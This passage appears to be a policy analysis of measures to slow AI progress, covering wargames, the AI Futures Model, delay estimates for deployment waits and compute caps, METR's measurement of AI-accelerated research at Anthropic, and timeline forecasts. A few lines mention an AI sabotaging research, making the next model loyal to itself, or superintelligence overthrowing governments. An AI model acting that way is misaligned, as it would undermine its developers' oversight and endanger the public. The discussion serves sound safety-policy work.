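The refusal to wait is harder to dismiss, because the players were free to choose. Many of them already worried about AI, so we might expect them to be more careful than a real company. But they were also trying to win a game, and nobody would die if they were wrong. A chief executive with doubts about a real system might hesitate longer, but would also face pressure to launch from investors, staff and perhaps a government. The games are reasonable evidence that concern about safety isn't enough to make people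 stop at the last moment, but they can't be used to estimate how often people would stop.

The AI Futures Project runs similar exercises and has used them to write forecasts, including about 25 for *AI 2027*, its detailed story of how superintelligence might arrive within a few years. The designers choose where each game begins. One version assumes that an unusually worried and competent American government leads an international agreement to pause. Players can discover what might go wrong with such an agreement, but not whether any government would propose one. Using exercises to write a forecast also risks circularity, because people who already expect AI to advance very quickly set up the games that help convince them of the details.

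The research organisation RAND runs exercises on a narrower question, which is what the US government would do on the day after an AI crisis. Players act as the president's most senior security advisers and recommend a response. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per run. RAND has since run hundreds.

Everyone in these exercises is on the same side, so they reveal little about how a rival would behave. They are better at showing what officials would want in a crisis but lack. After a scenario called Viral Uplift, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposed better monitoring of how AI capabilities spread, earlier warning of disease outbreaks, stronger intelligence work and ready-made plans for using all three. Such proposals depend much less on the odds the designer chose. If players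 in repeated runs ask for information that no agency collects, the government can start collecting it now, however likely the crisis is.

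## Computer models of how much time each slowdown measure would buy

A government that decided to slow AI down could choose among several measures, and it is hard to guess how much time each would gain. In the AI Futures Project's computer model, delaying a company's next big training run by six weeks gains two or three days. Making researchers wait two weeks before they use each new model gains two to four weeks if companies keep it up, even though it sounds less drastic.

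### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates research at a leading AI company. The company uses computing power, human staff, and the labour of its own AI models to write and run experiments. Successful experiments yield better software, which lets the company train a more capable model on the same chips. That model does more of the coding and research, so the next round goes faster.

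The forecasters supply projections of the company's compute and staff, but the simulation calculates the amount of AI labour. Two things slow the loop. Experiments need chips, so a company with unlimited AI coders would still have to wait for compute. Good ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last.

Effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) tracks how capable the company's models are. To translate effective compute into abilities, the forecasters extrapolate METR's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability.

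The simulation passes through a series of milestones:

- An automated coder can replace a company's entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would do better with it alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. It needs "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.
- A top-expert-dominating AI matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, so it can do nearly all white-collar work.
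- Superintelligence is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional. The forecasters require the first gap to be twice the second.

Once research is fully automated, the pace of progress depends on whether each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, the next two take 4.2 and 2.9 months, and doublings keep getting faster. If each takes 1.2 times as long, the next two take 7.2 and 8.6 months. Counting only gains in research taste, Eli Lifland's December 2025 parameter values gave a median ratio of 1.2, and doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. Progress is faster in the full model because the company also keeps adding chips.

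The forecasters run the simulation many times with different parameter values and report the median result. They have data for some of these values, but the AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses. One of these guesses is the time horizon an automated coder needs. In April 2026 the project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had cut his estimate from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him so much.

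### The estimates

| Measure | Delay to superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI | Delay to other milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | – | – | 2 to 3 days (dangerous capabilities) |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days (superintelligence) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (superintelligence, 60-day wait) |
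| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | – | – | About a year (intelligence explosion) |

In December 2026, Lifland published the estimates for the late training run and for how long the waits would delay the first two milestones. They are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low. The figures for the 60- to 90-day wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could still use minor upgrades immediately.

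Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model separately to produce the superintelligence estimates in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Their figures are somewhat higher than Lifland's, mainly because superintelligence is a later milestone, so the delay has longer to build up. The close match suggests the arithmetic is right, but it can't confirm the model, since both sets of figures depend on the same assumptions. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not buy the extra year or two he hopes for.

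The estimate for the cap, which would also start in January 2027, comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They call the estimate rough.

### Why a late training run costs so little

Gould and Bostock explain that a waiting period gains little time because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, a developer built each generation of models in half the time of the last, and four generations took 22.5 months. If each new model had to wait two months before doing research, the old model would keep working at half the new one's speed and complete one month's worth of the new model's work. Each wait would therefore delay progress by one month rather than two. Three waits come before the fourth generation is finished, so it would arrive after 25.5 months.

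In general, the time lost is the length of the wait multiplied by (1 − old speed/new speed). One training run matters little in the computer model, because a six-week training delay loses only two or three days of progress. By the formula, this means that research without the delayed AI model would go at 93 to 95% of the speed it would otherwise have reached.

That is plausible if the company can keep improving its existing AI models, such as through further training on practical tasks. Its researchers also keep looking for better methods during the delay, and the delayed run can use whatever they find. In most of the computer model's simulations, better software contributes more than larger training runs. For a similar reason, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes making developers wait before using a new model but not before training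 the next one. Blocking training would let unused improvements pile up and give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

A waiting period delays progress more than postponing a single training run does, because it applies to every model. The delay also grows as progress speeds up, because a two-week-old model is then further behind the newest one. Amodei aptly compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. With any fixed wait, the developer in the example could no longer produce infinitely many generations within two years, because its research could go only as fast as models that had completed the wait allowed.

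### Why limiting compute buys more

Larsen and Dean point out that any measure that slows AI development must either reduce one of its inputs or make the company use those inputs less efficiently. Delaying a training run does little to achieve either. A cap on compute reduces an input from the first day, whether or not a new model is about to appear.

In this example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, which covers any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments, preparing data, training better models and running AI workers for any of these purposes. Capping capabilities research at 15% of the company's compute would cut the compute used for it by a factor of 4.3.

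A formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough idea of the effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to make software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If the company's labour stayed the same, cutting compute by a factor of 4.3 would slow progress by a factor of 1.9, so a year's research would take about 23 months. If labour also fell by a factor of 4.3, the same research would take more than four years. The cap would reduce AI labour, which needs chips, but not human labour, so the delay should fall between these two cases. Larsen and Dean's estimate of about a year's delay is near the lower end of that range.

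This calculation ignores growth in the company's total compute. Once the total had grown by a factor of 4.3, the company would have as much compute for research as it had before the cap. A regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold the company to the same amount of research compute.

The calculation also shows that the time gained from a cap depends on how far away the intelligence explosion is when the cap begins. A cap that halves the speed of research doubles the time remaining, so it gains one year if the explosion is one year away and five years if it is five years away. Starting the cap six months late reduces the gain by six months.

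In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean judge caps about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They think a cap would bring an immediate slowdown, while a waiting period would have more long-term and structural benefits. If politics were not a constraint, they would combine the two, but they think the choice is close enough that advocates should push for whichever is more feasible.

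An estimate of days gained leaves out some benefits of making companies wait to use new models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that companies wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. This would also postpone when an AI doing the research could sabotage it or make the next model loyal to itself. A cap on compute, by contrast, would let companies use their newest and least understood models for any research that fits within the cap.

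A cap gives companies a reason to label capabilities research as safety research, and Larsen and Dean admit that they can't draw a sharp line between the two. A waiting period gives them a reason to pass off a better model as a minor upgrade. Either measure would therefore need outsiders to check what companies were doing.

### The speed-up the model did not expect

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts. Even with Kokotajlo's parameter values, the most aggressive in the group, its model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making overall progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Also in August, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI was making progress 1.7 times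 as fast, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

Under Greenblatt's formula, if the company had no additional compute, its people and models would have to do 2.6 times as much work to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

The forecasters looked for mistakes in the model's parameter values and structure but reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading suspects is how the model treats AI that can do almost all coding. A mistake there would fit the model's history. When the group replaced the model it had used for *AI 2027*, its median date for an AI that far outperforms human coders moved three to five years later. In the comparison that gave five years, about two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

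Part of that change corrected errors. The old model had neglected diminishing returns, and a bug had exaggerated the speed-up from partly automated coding. But fixing the bug accounted for only half of the reduction in that speed-up. The other half came from the forecasters' choice of a more pessimistic way to estimate how the speed-up would grow between now and full automation, which may have been an overcorrection.

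The size of the August forecast's error is uncertain because METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure were 1.3 and AI accounted for 80% of it, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2 times, and the forecast would probably look much more accurate.

Critics also doubt that AI caused so much of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Allowing for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half, and its speed-up to less than 1.4 times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from training models to reason at length that OpenAI got earlier. OpenAI's models began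 improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced such models, and Anthropic's models had a similar jump in late 2025.

If either critic is right, the model was less wrong than its authors fear, and waiting periods would gain less time than they estimate. A waiting period slows progress by withholding the newest AI's help, which matters less if most progress comes from chips or a new training method. Tadepalli therefore thinks the evidence favours limits on research compute.

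Other critics question parts of the model that the November evidence hardly tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's. Naam did not test the current model directly, but that model's forecasts of coding ability also start from METR's benchmark.

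In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli doubts that AI research alone is enough to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a top-expert-dominating AI. An AI might be excellent at improving other AIs and still need data from law firms or hospitals that takes years to collect. The estimated delays to the second milestone would then mean little, because progress towards it would depend on collecting that data, which neither a waiting period nor a cap directly limits.

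The model's dates have also moved a lot. After the shift to later dates in December 2025, they moved about a year and a half earlier in April 2026, and earlier again in November. The estimates of delay may be more reliable than the dates, because each estimate compares a simulation with a measure to one without it, and some errors affect both equally. Errors about how much AI contributes compared with chips don't cancel out. They could easily change how much time a wait gains relative to a cap, but they are unlikely to make one late training run look important.

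### What other models imply

Several other models treat the contribution of AI differently, and some of them matter much more for policy than the dispute over November. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats compute for experiments as the only input to better algorithms. If compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too. A waiting period would gain nothing in this model, because AI labour plays no part. This assumption, which the paper acknowledges is contestable, rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving itself faster and faster without more chips.

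The economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling every research input need not double the rate of progress. A second car factory can double output, but a second research team adds nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first. If he is right, the intelligence explosion would be slower than many forecasters expect, but cutting research inputs would also slow it by less.

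In models with later dates, any measure has more time to work. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows 40 simulated paths, most of which reach that level of automation in the early to mid-2030s. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, also simulates investment and the cost of expanding production quickly. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034. If that date were right and a cap starting in January 2027 halved the pace, the cap would delay AGI by about seven years rather than one. But both models predate the acceleration that METR reported in November.

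Tom Davidson, who built an earlier model of AI takeoff, expects faster progress. In his toy model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if a software-only singularity occurs. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

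METR's evidence persuaded Davidson that the first link is much stronger than expected, but only slightly changed Davidson's view of the second. Progress has roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of compute stopping it. This rules out the most pessimistic views about compute shortages, though shortages could still begin to matter later. For people who don't believe that AI caused the acceleration, the evidence is still more reason to think the third link is strong.

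A waiting period weakens the first link by keeping the most capable AI out of research. A cap weakens the second link because labour achieves less without enough chips to run experiments. The cap also leaves less compute for AI workers and training. If a shortage of compute begins to matter later, a cap should therefore gain more time than it would today, and a waiting period should gain less.

### What the extra time is worth

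These estimates of delay don't include how much the delay would reduce risk. Suppose that a launch today would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as in one of Bostrom's cases. A year's delay would lower the risk by 5 percentage points, four weeks by 0.4, and three days by less than 0.05. If safety work removed 90% of the remaining risk each year, the same delays would lower it by 45, 8 and just under 1 percentage points. If nobody used the time for safety work, or for anything else that made people better prepared, the delay would not lower the risk.

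Larsen and Dean's example suggests that little of the compute freed by a cap might go to safety. When the company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%, 32 percentage points go to serving customers. Only 7 points go to research with little effect on capabilities, which includes safety research. The delay would still be useful if governments used it to negotiate, and Larsen and Dean want the year to be used to work towards a more durable policy. They don't expect the year alone to be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

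Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that increases its safety research by taking compute either from customers or from capabilities research. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, cuts that chance to 51% without delaying any AI capability. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best plan Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

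This suggests that the amount of safety work matters far more than the delay. But the result depends on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured. The model also limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it doesn't cover slowdowns of many years. Within those limits, slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes the world to the dangers of existing models for longer.

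Lifland and colleagues proposed in August that companies be required to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on customers and at least 25% on safety research, and to publish nearly all the code and results from that safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else. Unlike a simple cap, this rule would guarantee that some of the compute taken from capabilities research went to safety.

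A slowdown can also lose some of the time it gains. According to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, pausing and resuming too early may leave less time later, when it would be most useful. Time can also be lost if capabilities jump at the end of a pause, as Bostrom feared. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that this happens only if the policy ends suddenly and companies can catch up with where they would have been. A company under Larsen and Dean's cap would be well placed to catch up because it could move its chips from customers back to research almost immediately. It probably couldn't recover the whole year, since it would still have to run the experiments it had missed. A regulator could also limit the jump by raising the cap gradually.

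## Measurements of whether AI is speeding up AI research

The time a waiting period or a compute cap would gain depends on how much AI now contributes to its own development. Outsiders can't infer this from product launches, because a company may use its best models for months before anyone else hears of them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to many of its internal records. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the closest look at the question that an outside group has published, though the public version omits much of the evidence.

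### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, for a total effort equal to about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed around 15 people and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. The team didn't try out unreleased models itself, but it learned when each one became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place both the models the company sold and those it never sold on the same timeline.

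The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's analysis choices, such as what to assume about the spread of task difficulty. Other choices give values from 1.1, which would mean hardly any speed-up, to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

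Such choices matter because an index has to convert percentages into points. Such indices usually assume an S-shaped relation between a model's ability and its test score, so raising a score from 95% to 98% takes about as much extra ability as raising it from 60% to 80%. Anthropic's models increasingly score near the maximum on its benchmarks, so a few questions can now change the index a lot.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look larger than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

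It also matters whether the pace changed for good or the scores jumped once, because a steeper slope adds more every month, whereas a company mostly gets the benefit of moving to a larger model only once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at the release of Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models. Adding the unreleased models makes a single jump hard to believe and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but a jump followed by a more modest acceleration is still possible. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits quite well.

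METR based its overall judgement that progress was about twice as fast on more than the index. For example, it calculated from figures in a private Anthropic document that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers can therefore see from the index that a speed-up is likely, but they have to trust METR for much of the case that it is as large as two times. Not everyone on the METR team agreed with this overall judgement.

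### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This doesn't address Tadepalli's objection, which concerns the compute researchers use for experiments.

METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the index began to climb faster. If the pace has been steady since then, AI's contribution must have grown while the other causes faded. That may well have happened, since a new training method could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could have sustained it. But in that case the break in the index is poor evidence that AI was responsible, and the 80% must be based largely on the interviews and on data the public can't see.

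The index's history gives another reason for doubt. Epoch AI found that the best score among all developers began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic got the same speedup from reasoning models later, and points out that if AI assistance had doubled the pace a second time, the best models would now be improving at four times the original rate, which they are not.

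Anthropic staff disagree about how much AI has helped. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". For now, AI's effect comes mostly from helping people work faster.

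If METR is right about AI's share, people and models must be doing much more work than before. Linch argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026) that doubling overall progress takes far more than twice the research work. Under Greenblatt's formula, it would take 3.5 times as much work with the same compute.

The direct evidence on individual productivity is consistent with a large effect, but none of it is strong. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before, which is doubtful if models write longer code than people do. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

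In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work by about 12 times on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that it is hard to get people to judge such things accurately. Even if the staff were right about their own work, research as a whole may have sped up by less, because someone who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

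A controlled experiment would be better evidence, but one has become hard to run. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. That August, it began a larger experiment with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that the second experiment's results became unreliable because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. AI probably helped those developers most, so the experiment would understate the benefit. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and they couldn't accurately time people who ran several AI agents at once.

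### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures progress without relying on benchmarks. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is 1.39 if the model gave that token a 25% chance, and 0.69 if it gave it a 50% chance. The average loss over a test text is called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to that average, and a perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

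Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, believes that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict text and that other methods mainly make use of it. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on part of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* call this their best test of this kind because a model can't have memorised the code from the internet.

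*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis, fits two straight lines to the loss data, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability that its models typically gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. That multiple of 7.1 depends on how METR fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

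Part of the break could come from the way OpenAI measured loss. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI admits the test text is small, and Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that cuts text into larger pieces gives the model fewer but harder guesses, which raises its average loss per token even if it predicts the whole text equally well. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the graph may understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the contrast with later progress.

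A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had made less progress than it could have and then caught up. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described Spud, the code name for a model that appeared around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people did the research at an ordinary pace, and OpenAI then used it in several larger training runs in quick succession. gw doesn't insist that this explanation is true, but treats it as the default unless another is better supported.

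A rough calculation suggests that the backlog could account for most of the break, with or without help from AI. Between February and November 2026, loss fell by about 0.12 on METR's trend. If that progress really belongs to the previous two years as well as to those nine months, loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year over the whole period, which is 2.7 times the old rate instead of 7.1. Even 2.7 is a little too high, because the stall itself lowered the old rate. Future models should help to test this explanation, since progress would slow once the backlog ran out.

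Anthropic's figures give some support to this explanation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. One would expect this if a stall at OpenAI caused much of the sharp break in its curve and something common to both companies caused the rest. The common cause could be AI assistance or better training methods that people found. The two companies used different test texts, so the levels of their curves can't be compared directly.

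### Why capability indices show no such break

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break in trend in early 2026, though both should if OpenAI's models began improving seven times as fast then.

In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a reason. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens, the text they produce while working towards an answer. Both abilities raise benchmark scores, and the balance between them has changed over time in OpenAI's models. On this view, OpenAI's models could have improved mainly through longer reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and more through pretraining in 2026, so the index kept rising at a similar rate. Techkoll stresses that METR offers this only as a possible explanation and that such notes get less review than its main reports.

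Other evidence makes the idea plausible. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. The two were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127. The difference is largely due to reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards good results. Kaplan likewise says large-scale reinforcement learning made models much more capable while barely changing their loss.

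In April 2026 Epoch AI compared four measures of AI progress and found that three had accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Extra output tokens are likely to help less under those conditions. Epoch AI also suggests that developers had not aimed their training at the test.

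More worryingly, benchmarks may have become too easy to register the latest gains in full. The full title of METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Either way, the factor of seven measures how quickly OpenAI's models got better at predicting code, and nobody knows how to convert it into a rate of progress towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

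### How late each measure is and how it could mislead

| Measure | What it measures | When it is available | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Success on tasks with clear answers | After training; for outsiders, usually after release | Benchmarks near their ceiling, tuning to tests, choice of scale |
| Pretraining loss | How well a model predicts text before later training | During and after pretraining; for outsiders, when a company publishes it | Misses reinforcement learning; depends on the test text and tokenizer |
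| Code merged | How much code a company adds to its software | Daily, inside the company | Longer code, or more code without better research |
| Staff polls | How much faster people think they work | Within days | Poor self-judgement; delays elsewhere in the company |
| Controlled experiments | How much AI changes the time people take on a task | After months | Heavy users of AI refuse to take part |

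The measures available earliest are mostly the least relevant to what policymakers need to know. A company can count its code daily, but the count doesn't show whether its next model will be better. Pretraining loss is the best compromise, because it is available before a model has finished training and measures something about the model itself. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, though he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Its usefulness to a government depends on whether companies keep publishing it.

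Capability indices detect an acceleration late, because it takes several models to distinguish a change of trend from one lucky result. The acceleration that METR dates to October 2025 became public 13 months later, in its November 2026 assessment. By then Anthropic, at 1.9 times the old pace, had made progress that would previously have taken more than two years. Also in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

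Waiting for the measures to agree would be a mistake, since they measure different things and their results arrive at different times. A sudden fall in loss or a surge in code output is a good reason to bring in evaluators, but weak evidence that research has sped up by any particular amount. On the present evidence, Anthropic's progress has very probably sped up, and AI is probably an important cause. METR's 80% figure is the least certain of its main figures and matters most for choosing between a waiting period and a compute cap.

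### Whether the speed-up will compound or fade

After progress has doubled in speed, a second doubling depends on whether better models add research effort faster than good ideas get harder to find, so the first doubling isn't enough to predict the second.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, one step is the progress that a company used to make in a year. The company now works at twice that pace, so the first step takes six months. Each step doubles the research work that people and models can do together, while compute stays the same. Under Greenblatt's formula, each step then makes research 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast.

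If each step also requires 1.2 times as much research progress as the one before, it takes 1.2/1.46 = 0.82 times as long. The first four steps then take 6, 4.9, 4.0 and 3.3 months, and the speed-up compounds. If each step instead requires 1.7 times as much, it takes 1.16 times as long as the one before. The first four steps then take 6, 7.0, 8.1 and 9.4 months, and the company gradually slows towards its old pace.

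More chips would shorten the steps in both cases, while a bottleneck would lengthen them, for instance if models proposed experiments faster than the company could run them. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. If the speed-up came instead from a backlog of research or a new training method, it could fade without any bottleneck once the company had used up the gain.

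According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's data can't yet show whether it does. In the example, the first two steps take 10.9 months if the speed-up compounds and 13.0 months if it fades. The average pace over those two steps would be 2.2 times the old rate if it compounds and 1.85 times if it fades, and both figures are well within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The difference becomes obvious only around the fourth step, which the company completes after 18 months if the speed-up compounds and after 30 months if it fades.

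## Forecasts and surveys of experts

METR's data can't yet show whether the speed-up will compound, but forecasters have predicted dates for the transition, ranging from 2027 to the second half of the century. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate would come far too late under some of these forecasts and in good time under others.

### The main forecasts

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expects faster progress than anyone else in the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved its dates only slightly that month, so most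 of the change came in the autumn. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change.

The group estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The group also selected the simulation runs in which AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, and the median date in those runs is February 2027. These results agree fairly well, but most of the methods rely on data from one company, and the selected runs were rare even under Kokotajlo's settings.

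Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, estimates that Anthropic's researchers must get about ten times as much work done for overall progress to double. Greenblatt's formula gives 3.5 times. Cotra's estimate is higher mainly because it also accounts for the share of progress that comes from larger training runs and for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra's naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year assumes that better models keep pushing the figure up.

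Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a 1 in 3 chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks AI might surpass top experts at all intellectual work on computers in three to four years, as 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of a discussion among three researchers.

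The slowest of the main forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a poll taken between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, was 2047. People often quote these dates without mentioning that they assume AGI arrives before 2100. Combining the experts' two answers gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% by the late 2050s.

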